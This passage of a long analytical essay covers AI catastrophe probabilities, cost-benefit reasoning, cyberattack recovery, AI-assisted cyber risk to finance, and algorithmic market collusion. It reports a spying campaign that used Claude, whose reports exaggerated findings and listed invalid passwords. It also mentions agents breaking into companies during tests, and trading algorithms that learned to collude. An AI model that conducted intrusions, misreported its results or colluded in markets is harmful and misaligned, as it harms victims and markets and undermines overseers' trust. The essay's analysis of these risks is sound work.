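In the last case, the danger may not exist at all. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, a 5% chance that it arrives in any given year, so the initial risk is about 1% a year. The total risk can never exceed 20%, however long people wait. After 50 years without a disaster, the yearly risk has fallen to about 0.1%, because people now have good reason to think there was never any danger.

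A safe track record is reassuring only if the technology stays the same. Ten safe years with one AI system are good evidence about that system, but much weaker evidence about a successor that can do things the first one couldn't. If developers release a more capable system every few months, people have to partly reassess its safety with each release.

The yearly risk can also fall because people work on it. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk rises as people get richer, until they put enough research into safety to bring it down again. In the table, a risk that halves every ten years adds up to less than 14% even if this continues forever. A society that expects its yearly risk to fall can therefore accept a higher risk now than one that expects it to stay the same. But it needs a reason to expect the fall, such as a safety method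 that is improving faster than the systems it has to control.

### Probabilities without a basis

All these calculations need a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify one to a sceptic when the risk is human extinction caused by AI. They describe two ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers (a reference class), and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past observations and a physical model of how asteroids move. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it resembles nothing that has happened and nobody has a reliable model of it. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is no better than a guess.

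Their best evidence is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

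A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is right about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster is perfectly accurate, and another is equally good except that she never gives any event a probability below 1%. She would greatly overstate the probability of every very rare disaster, but her scores would be only slightly worse. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with one common scoring method would take about a hundred million forecasts, assuming the forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, roughly a hundred thousand might be enough, but nobody has made that many forecasts either.

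The three-round survey by Saeri and colleagues, which they call a Delphi study, is a good test of the objection, because it covers more familiar harms over only five years. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so 84 of them judged cyberattacks and weapons. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Their average probabilities of catastrophic harm by late 2030 were:

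| Risk | If organisations and governments carry on as they are | With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The study has no separate figure for market manipulation, although the experts judged finance one of the three most vulnerable sectors. Its term "pragmatic efforts" is deliberately vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

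The ranges in brackets understate how much the experts disagreed, because they show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average. An average of 21% could mean that all 84 experts said 21%, or that 20 said 80% and the other 64 said 2.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts mostly agreed on the typical size of the harm but differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, because a few high ones can determine the result. The average is still the right number for an expected-value calculation if each expert is equally likely to be right, but a government that relied on it might be acting on the opinion of a small minority.

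The threshold for calling a harm catastrophic matters just as much. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion for financial losses, but raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, rather than their 1 million, produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030.

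The study therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor only in part. Saeri and colleagues say that estimates for cyberattacks can be based partly on records of past cybercrime, but that no such records exist for misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, which the experts disagreed about more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a difference of degree. Their objection is very strong for estimates of extinction by 2100, weaker for a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030, and weak for the cost of ordinary fraud next year.

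Any decision about a safeguard implies a limit on the probabilities, even if nobody estimates them. Take again a safeguard that costs 5 and might prevent a loss of 20,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the safeguard lowers the probability of that loss by less than 0.025 percentage points, and one that adopts it is acting as if the reduction is larger. If the government writes its estimate down, other people can challenge it.

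In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely on robust policies, such as their "no regret" measures for resilience. This is good advice where such policies exist, and better reporting of AI incidents is probably one. But governments have limited budgets and must choose among robust policies, and some decisions have no robust option. For example, publishing the parameters of a dangerous model may be a mistake if the pessimists are right, and banning publication may be a mistake if they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting access could make catastrophic risks worse is also a judgement about probabilities.

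A break-even figure is more useful here than a forecast. People who disagree by a factor of a hundred about how well safety spending works may still agree that Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion has a better chance of success than the 1 in 65,000 it needs to break even. For more expensive measures, such as a long pause in development, the break-even figure falls within the range where informed people disagree, so no calculation will settle whether those measures are worthwhile.

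Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, even with better estimates, a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a serious reason not to ban open-weight models because of one group's guess. But the people those models might harm can also ask what justifies the risk to them, especially if the benefits go to others.

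### Who gains and who loses

A cost-benefit sum adds everyone's gains and losses together. The usual justification is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If an AI system earns its developer $100 million and enables frauds that cost pensioners $60 million, it passes by $40 million, even if the pensioners receive no compensation.

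Defenders of the test reply that governments make thousands of decisions, so someone who loses from one will usually gain from others. They add that it is more efficient to choose the policies with the largest total benefit and then help the losers through taxes and welfare. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do something like this for AI by compensating people who lose from automation and by taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

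This reply works for financial losses, provided that governments actually pay. It is weaker if the same people lose repeatedly. Experts in the Delphi study ranked users and the public as the most vulnerable, and thought the companies that supply computing power were vulnerable to only a few of the 24 risks. The reply fails when victims die, because they can't be compensated, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

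Consent can sometimes make up for a lack of compensation. A surgeon may expose a patient to a 2% risk of death if the patient understands and accepts it. Somebody who uses an AI agent to manage their savings has accepted at least some of the risk. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack has accepted none and may never have used AI. Nobody can ask every person on Earth to consent to a global risk, so the nearest substitute is a decision by elected governments. A developer could correctly conclude from Jones's formula that its system is worth a 1% chance of extinction and still have no authority to take that chance for everybody else.

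Liability also matters because it changes what companies do before any harm occurs. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. In one example, a disaster would cost society four times the sector's output, and a firm in that sector bears only half of that cost. With the slower-growing technology, firms complete adoption about twelve years too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that floods its platform with false information, so the sector where the harm to democracy is greatest could be among the first to adopt it.

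A tax equal to the part of the expected damage that firms don't bear would correct this. In the sector just described, the tax would start at about 71% of the output that the new technology produces and fall to about 19% after 30 years without a disaster. Governments would need to know a great deal about each sector to set such taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a simpler rule, which bans the technology from the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

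Liability for harm is difficult to enforce when it's unclear what caused a loss, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful inventions. Gans cites a study in which patents for medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A company with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a $500 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. Compulsory insurance raises that limit, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy in which it holds its assets, so harms of that size have to be regulated before they happen.

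## Cyberattacks: what they have cost and how the damage was repaired

Companies have decades of practice at recovering from cyberattacks. The claim that people can repair the damage holds up well for the companies, but less well for the people whose data or medical treatment depended on them. This evidence comes from a period when scarce experts needed days or weeks to prepare a large attack, and AI may be changing that.

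### How an organisation recovers

Recovery from ransomware, the kind of attack in which criminals encrypt files and demand a ransom, usually goes like this:

1. Staff disconnect the affected machines to stop the damage spreading. Somebody has to notice the attack and have the authority to halt a hospital's or factory's systems in the middle of a working day.
2. Investigators work out how the attackers got in and what they touched. They need activity logs that the attackers haven't altered.
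3. Technicians wipe the machines and reinstall everything, starting with the system that decides who may log in. They need clean copies of the software and a list of what the organisation runs, which many organisations don't have.
4. They restore the data from a backup that the attackers couldn't reach.
5. They check that the data are complete and that nothing of the attackers' remains. Only staff who know what the records should look like can do part of this work.
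6. They reconnect the systems, the most urgent first, and persuade customers and suppliers that it is safe to connect to them again.

Engineers call the third step a "bare metal" rebuild when they start from machines with nothing on them. It is slow, but it is safer than cleaning a machine that attackers have controlled, because one overlooked program could let them back in. A company that skips the second step may finish the rebuild and then lose its systems again to the same attackers.

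Choosing which backup to restore can be difficult. Suppose attackers spend 40 days inside a hospital's network before they encrypt anything. Last night's backup has the latest test results but may contain the attackers' software. A backup from seven weeks ago is probably clean but lacks seven weeks of results. Technicians can reinstall the programs from the manufacturers' copies and take only the records from the recent backup, which works unless the attackers changed the records too. If the attackers also destroyed the backups, the hospital may have to retype what it can from paper.

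None of this makes stolen data secret again or gives patients back the weeks they spent waiting for treatment.

### What past failures cost

Four of these five cases were attacks. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident.

| Event | Estimated cost | Time to recover | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | About ten days for the main rebuild at the shipping company Maersk | The victims and some of their insurers |
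| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | $3.1 billion in 2024 for its owner | Weeks for the main services, nine months for the last | The owner, and clinics that waited for payments |
| Synnovis, June 2024 | About £33 million for the company | Several months | The company, London hospitals and their patients |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | More than $5 billion for the 500 largest US companies | Hours to about ten days | Mostly CrowdStrike's customers |
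| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | £1.9 billion for the UK economy | Five weeks to restart production, about ten to return to normal | The company and its suppliers |

The estimates cover different things (the whole world, one country, one company), so they can't be used to rank the events.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but nobody could unlock the files it encrypted, so its victims had to rebuild their systems. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, whose target was apparently Ukraine. At Maersk, the program destroyed almost every copy of the directory that records who may use the company's network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in 2018 that one copy survived because a power cut had taken the company's office in Ghana offline. Maersk's chairman said that staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, while the company handled most of its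 cargo by hand. Without the power cut, the repair would probably have taken much longer.

Deciding who would pay for the damage took longer than repairing it. The American drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, several of which refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in 2024, more than six years after the attack. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has since required many cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to cripple a country, so the worst attacks are among the least likely to be insured.

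A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and payments for a large share of American clinics, left many of them unpaid for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth, lent them about $9 billion and rebuilt the platform from scratch. Of the hospitals surveyed by the American Hospital Association, 74% said the attack directly affected patient care. UnitedHealth also paid a $22 million ransom, but a second criminal group later claimed to have the data and demanded more. The stolen files contained data on about 190 million people, over half the US population.

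A cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. In June 2025, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors. Such a link is difficult to prove. In 2020 a woman died after a cyberattack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go to another hospital farther away, but German prosecutors dropped the case because they couldn't show that the delay had killed her. Estimates of what a cyberattack cost rarely include deaths like these.

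The CrowdStrike outage shows that repairs can take days even in very favourable conditions. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but crashed machines often couldn't receive the fix, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. There were no attackers, the backups were intact, and the cause was known within hours. It still took about ten days to restore 99% of the machines. One insurer estimated that insurance covered only 10% to 20% of the losses of the largest US companies.

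A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) left its factories undamaged but idle for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses cyber incidents, estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers whose deliveries stopped. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help JLR keep paying its suppliers. JLR reported direct costs of £196 million for the quarter in which the attack began, roughly a tenth of the estimated loss to the economy. Most of the rest was lost production, so the speed of a recovery can matter far more than its cost.

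### Whether the damage has a ceiling

Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance specialist who studies cyber conflict, argues that the damage from cyberattacks is limited because people can usually reverse it. Software is easier to replace than a bridge. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours. Replacing a large transformer destroyed by a missile can take months. By Johansmeyer's count, the twenty or so costliest cyberattacks since 1998 did roughly $300 billion of damage in total, adjusted for inflation, an amount that natural disasters can cost in a single year.

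This is good evidence about past attacks but weaker evidence that cyber damage has a limit. Reversibility limits how much an attack destroys, but the cost of an interruption also depends on how long it lasts. JLR incurred most of its losses while nothing was physically broken. If an attack stopped payments across a continent, the daily loss would be far larger, and the total would depend on how quickly people could restart them.

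In 2023, Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system. In their scenario, the attack costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, which is 350 times the estimate for NotPetya. The mildest version costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme costs $16 trillion. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so even $16 trillion is about 3% of what the world produces in five years. That would be a terrible recession, but societies could recover from it.

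These totals depend on assumptions about how long the disruption would last and how badly it would damage confidence, and nobody has observed a case from which to estimate either. Lloyd's also sells cyber insurance, so it gains when companies worry about cyberattacks. Still, the scenario shows that a trillion-dollar attack can't be ruled out just because none has happened so far.

Attacks can also do physical damage. In a 2015 scenario, Lloyd's imagined attackers damaging 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaving 93 million people without power. The estimated cost was between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Engineers can't restore a generator from a backup, and some purely digital damage may be almost as slow to repair. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, mentions a worst case in the UK's National Risk Register in which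 attackers overwrite financial systems that could take years to restore.

Johansmeyer's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a cyberattack alone would cause an existential catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to expect future attacks to cost about as much as past ones. Past attacks cost less than they might have partly because few people could carry out large ones, and AI could enable more people to do so.

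### What AI has changed so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude's reports exaggerated its findings and sometimes listed passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check them.

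The account is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it included too little technical detail for them to verify it. If it is accurate, AI had already replaced much of the skilled labour that such a campaign needs.

Models have improved since then. In May 2026, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement on the subject. According to the FCA, current frontier models can already achieve more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply.

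Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey (2026), notes Anthropic's claim that by 22 May 2026 Mythos had identified 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a correction (a patch) and get every user to install it, and much open-source software has few people to do this.

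The time available for that work is shrinking. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), from the body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, explains that people who find a flaw usually give the software maker 90 days to fix it before they make it public. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. Releasing a patch doesn't end the danger, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw while many users have yet to install it.

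### The burden of patching

Banks test patches before installing them, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can.

Suppose a bank installs 15 critical patches a week and tests them so well that only one in 2,000 causes an outage. It will have an outage about once every two and a half years. If AI finds more flaws and the bank has to install 60 patches a week, it can expect about three outages every two years if it tests them equally well. If it has to cut its testing to keep pace, and one patch in 500 now causes an outage, it can expect about six a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how finding more flaws could make a bank less reliable even if nobody attacks it.

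Bailey warns that even without malicious use, a much higher volume of known flaws could endanger the whole financial system, because companies would have to change interconnected systems faster and more often. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a bank can patch quickly and risk outages, or test carefully and stay exposed for longer. It can also deal with the worst flaws first, but attackers may be able to combine several minor flaws into a serious one. The note cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of what a faulty update can do to the financial system.

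Part of the problem is outside the banks' control. Many rely on old systems whose designers gave little thought to security, or on suppliers who are slow to issue patches. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that a recent warning to European regulators included a demand that authorities act on poor patching by large technology companies.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

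The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run, as it says they did from earlier technological shifts. Both expectations are plausible. Attackers need only one unpatched system, while defenders have to test their changes and keep services such as banking running as they work. But AI can help developers find flaws before they release a product, and once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the patch, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. The ESRB expects the benefits for defenders to arrive gradually over the next few years, so the risky period could be long.

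*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) is a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. According to the paper, AI reduces the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack, but it also helps defenders find flaws, detect intruders and respond to incidents.

Bailey thinks the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly firms improve their defences, which side the next advances in AI help more, and how soon criminals get access to frontier models. In July 2026 he listed several limits on attackers. Success in a simulated network didn't prove that a model could reliably defeat a well-defended company. The best models struggled to work covertly for long periods and were expensive to run at scale, and the most powerful versions were available only to trusted partners. He added that nobody should count on these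 limits lasting.

Some have already weakened. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* notes that AI agents and open-weight models have become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents, including some in which agents broke into companies during tests, show how hard such systems are to control. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank also warned that open-weight models may be cheaper to run than closed ones and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

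Restricted access gives defenders time only until open-weight models catch up. UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks, cites evidence from the government's AI Security Institute that these models may be only four to eight months behind. A bank could need nearly four months of that just to write a plan. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Central Bank gave 110 banks until the end of October to produce a plan for dealing with AI-assisted attacks.

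Restrictions can also keep the tools from defenders. The early-access programmes at first favoured American institutions, and when Anthropic and OpenAI extended them to the EU, some member states still lacked access. The ESRB then reported that Anthropic had effectively halted Glasswing, citing US export controls. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. A head start of a few months is still useful to defenders if they have the model during that time and use it.

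There is still little evidence that attackers are winning. In early December 2026, Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* cited European Banking Authority figures showing nearly 5,500 reports of serious IT incidents from financial firms between January 2025 and September 2026, more than 4,000 of them from banks. The total includes ordinary faults as well as attacks, and the reporting rules are new, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The expectation that attackers will have an advantage in the near term is based mainly on what models can do and how slowly institutions patch, and very little on any measured rise in losses.

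### The warnings of 2026

Financial authorities nevertheless became much more worried during 2026. The ESRB (2026) raised its assessment of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It published its warning on 7 July, the same day as the Bank of England's summer *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which also linked rapid advances in AI to greater cyber risk.

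At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 financial crisis, sent a letter to G20 finance ministers. In it, the FSB's chair warned that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and so undermine confidence in markets (FSB, 2026). Martin reports that the chair called this the most immediate concern for the global financial system. In an accompanying statement, the FSB (2026) asked financial institutions to make sure that they and their most important suppliers could recover from an attack.

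The warnings are less independent than their number suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, says that the FSB and the International Monetary Fund reached similar conclusions independently. But Andrew Bailey chairs the FSB and also runs the Bank of England, and all of these bodies rely on much the same few tests and on what AI companies tell them. Supervisors also have more to lose from missing a crisis than from predicting one that never comes. Their agreement is reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't establish how probable a crisis is.

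The ESRB illustrates its concerns with three imaginary scenarios and deliberately gives them no probabilities. In the mildest, criminals attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. Most banks absorb their losses, but frightened customers move their money to bigger ones, so even healthy small banks suffer. In another, foreign intelligence services get into large banks and authorities and quietly copy their secrets for months. Payments continue as normal and nothing needs rebuilding, but the lost confidentiality can't be restored. In the most severe, the backup arrangements can't cope when a hostile state attacks several payment and settlement systems at once, spreads false information to cause panic, and leaks its AI model so that criminals join in.

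### Why simultaneous failures are harder to repair

Most companies write recovery plans for a failure of their own and assume that other companies will still be working. In a wider attack, a bank may find that twenty other banks need the same team of investigators, or that the cloud company it planned to rent spare computers from is also under attack. According to the ESRB, the stability of the financial system has so far depended on attacks seldom succeeding or overlapping. AI threatens both conditions because it makes attacks cheaper to carry out and easier to coordinate.

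An attack that hits several institutions at once can also destroy the information needed to repair the damage. Suppose a bank loses six hours of records. It can still trace payments its customers made to a second bank, because that bank recorded them too. But if both banks lost the same six hours because they used the same damaged software, they have to reconstruct the payments from receipts and what customers tell them, some of which will be wrong or dishonest. Until they finish, other institutions may refuse to deal with them because nobody knows what they owe.

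Reconnecting becomes harder too. If one bank is attacked, the others can wait until it proves that its systems are clean, but if thirty are attacked, each has to decide whether it is safe to reconnect to the other twenty-nine, and a mistake by any of them could reinfect the rest. Somebody, probably a central bank, has to coordinate the order in which they reconnect, and it needs its own systems to do so.

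Shared suppliers make such failures more likely. Banks use many of the same cloud companies, security products and open-source components, and Stanciuc points out that they may have no alternative when a supplier fails. The problem is worst for the systems that handle payments between banks or that calculate and settle what traders owe one another, because a country can't easily replace its main payment system, whereas a customer whose bank is down for a day may have an account elsewhere. These failures can also happen without an attack. In its November warning, the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

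Better planning can reduce the damage. The Bank of England wants its tests of the financial system to put more weight on disruption at many firms at once. Bailey says the Bank is also considering whether to set higher expectations for the most important systems, such as being able to rebuild them from bare metal in an isolated environment. The FSB's letter, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, also calls for institutions to be able to restore critical systems from bare metal.

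Bailey also suggests a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while engineers repair the main system. It might let people buy food and receive wages, for example, but not trade shares. Lost time accounts for so much of the cost of past attacks that this could be worth more than a somewhat faster rebuild. But a stand-in or second supplier that uses the same software as the main system may fail with it, and a bank may not know in advance that they share software. EU rules require most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may omit the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source components they all share.

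## Market manipulation: what can be undone and what cannot

Market manipulation is harder to repair than a cyberattack on a bank, after which technicians usually know what they are trying to restore. People have made real trades at the false prices, and a buyer may have resold the shares a second later. Exchanges are good at stopping a sudden fall and reversing absurd trades, but they can do much less for people whose losses are gradual or for a bank that has run out of money.

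### How AI could manipulate a market

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to buy 5,000 shares cheaply. She offers 100,000 for sale just above the current price, and other traders, expecting a fall, lower their prices. She then buys her 5,000 and withdraws the offer. Ordinary software can already do this in fractions of a second. An AI system could also learn which patterns of orders work best, and perhaps which ones the exchange doesn't detect.

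False news can move prices too. In August 2000, a man who had bet against the technology company Emulex issued a fake press release saying that its chief executive had resigned. The shares fell about 60% within minutes before Nasdaq halted trading. He made roughly $240,000, while investors who sold in the panic lost more than $100 million. Today he could also forge a video of the resignation and spread it through hundreds of fake accounts.

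Traders can also collude by not competing as hard as they could. The collusion is tacit if they never agree to it, as when each has learned that undercutting the others starts a price war. Learning algorithms might arrive at tacit collusion by trial and error, without anyone at the firms knowing.

Trading software can cause the same price swings as deliberate manipulation without anyone intending it. Intent matters in court, but a pension fund that sold at the bottom loses the same amount either way.

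### What the tools of repair restore

| Tool | What it restores | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Time to check the news and find buyers | People who have already sold, or who need to sell during the halt |
| Cancelled trades | The money and shares of both parties | People whose price was bad, but not bad enough to qualify |
| Delayed settlement | A chance to stop a payment before it is final | Users of markets that settle instantly |
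| Fines and restitution | Some of the victims' money, often years later | Victims whom nobody can identify |
| Central bank lending | Cash for sound institutions that can't sell assets fast enough | Insolvent institutions, and those without access |

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. But halts can backfire if people rush to sell before one begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full closure at 7%. On the fourth trading day the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators abandoned the system that evening.

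US shares settle one business day after the trade, which gives firms some time to catch a mistake. The delay doesn't cancel a mistaken trade by itself, and until settlement each side risks the other going bankrupt.

Fines can take much longer. Traders at JPMorgan spoofed the markets in precious metals and US government bonds between 2008 and 2016, and the bank paid $920 million in 2020. Only about a third of that was restitution for victims.

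Central banks lend cash against assets such as government bonds, so that institutions don't all have to sell them at once. Traditionally they lent mainly to banks. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April* (2025) notes that a facility for other financial institutions opened for applications in January 2025. It is for firms such as pension funds and insurers, so a hedge fund in trouble would still have to find cash elsewhere.

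### Sudden crashes and how they ended

On 6 May 2010, at 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion that tracked the S&P 500. According to a report by two US regulators, its computer program sold in proportion to trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The contracts' price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

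Individual shares kept falling for longer, because many firms had switched off their trading programs while staff checked what was happening. Some shares sold for a cent. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. If someone had sold a $100 share for $41, the sale still stood.

This "flash crash" involved some manipulation, but the large sale was genuine. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Regulators said his false orders in the same futures had contributed to the crash, though several economists doubt that they had much effect. The five-second pause was too short for people to assess what was happening, but people had designed it in advance, and they decided when to resume trading and which trades to cancel.

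The failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, on 1 August 2012 was purely an error. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and an old program on that server started sending orders by mistake. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Share prices recovered quickly, but exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company, which left the original shareholders with a lasting loss. A competitor took Knight over the following year.

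False news caused the other two crashes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value but recovered within minutes as the agency's journalists and the White House denied the story. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, and its motive was apparently political.

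On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on the same platform. The S&P 500 slipped by less than 0.2% between 10:06 and 10:09 a.m. and had recovered by 10:11, before the local fire department denied the explosion at 10:27. Traders didn't need the denial, probably because the image was crude and thousands of people near the Pentagon could see that nothing had happened. A forged document about a bank's hidden losses would be much harder to check in five minutes.

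### Collusion without an agreement

Tacit collusion may cause no crash at all, so nothing triggers a halt. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to see whether trading algorithms would learn to collude on their own. Each round works as follows:

1. The simulation draws an asset's true value and reveals it to a few speculators, who decide how much to trade.
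2. Other traders place random orders, and a further group buys more when the price is low, whatever the asset is really worth.
3. A market maker, who takes the other side of the remaining orders, sets the price. It tries to avoid both a large stock of assets and a price far from the true value.

If the asset is worth $110 and trades at $100, every speculator wants to buy. Large orders push the price towards $110, which shrinks everyone's profit. The speculators would earn the most as a group if they all bought modestly, but each is tempted to buy more.

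The speculators are Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of how much each action earns and experiment less as they learn. They can't communicate, and they remember only the last round's price and asset value. They still learn to trade less aggressively, and they earn more than they would by competing. Prices then contain less information about the asset's true value, and other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price.

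One way the programs reach this result is by learning to punish one another, which happens when there is little random trading and prices respond weakly to information. A suspicious price movement sets off a spell of aggressive trading that cuts everyone's profits, so the programs earn more by holding back.

When there is a lot of random trading, or prices are efficient, punishment doesn't work, and the programs collude because of a flaw in how they learn. Large orders have volatile results, so a program may stop placing them after an unlucky loss. It then never gets the results that would show the loss was bad luck. After a lucky gain, it keeps placing large orders and the luck averages out. The programs all become too cautious, which happens to benefit them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

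Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. They gave every speculator the same simple algorithm with identical settings, which helps collusion, though they say collusion doesn't require it. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Yang (2025) questions whether real firms would train an algorithm for so long, and whether they would have enough data when market conditions keep changing. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) had already noted that some earlier results disappear with random noise, and that better learners might find it harder to collude.

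Dou and colleagues reply that firms would stick to basic algorithms, because if one upgraded, it would start a race that wiped out everybody's profits. That seems doubtful, since trading firms already spend heavily to be slightly faster than their rivals.

More recent work suggests that training time may be less of an obstacle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms that price their products with a more advanced algorithm. The algorithms could learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, which would take 137 years at one round a day but only about six months of trading at one a minute. In 36% of the simulations, they learned to punish undercutting severely enough to make it unprofitable. But customers' demand in the model was perfectly predictable, which is far from true of a stock market.

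The best real-world evidence also comes from product prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

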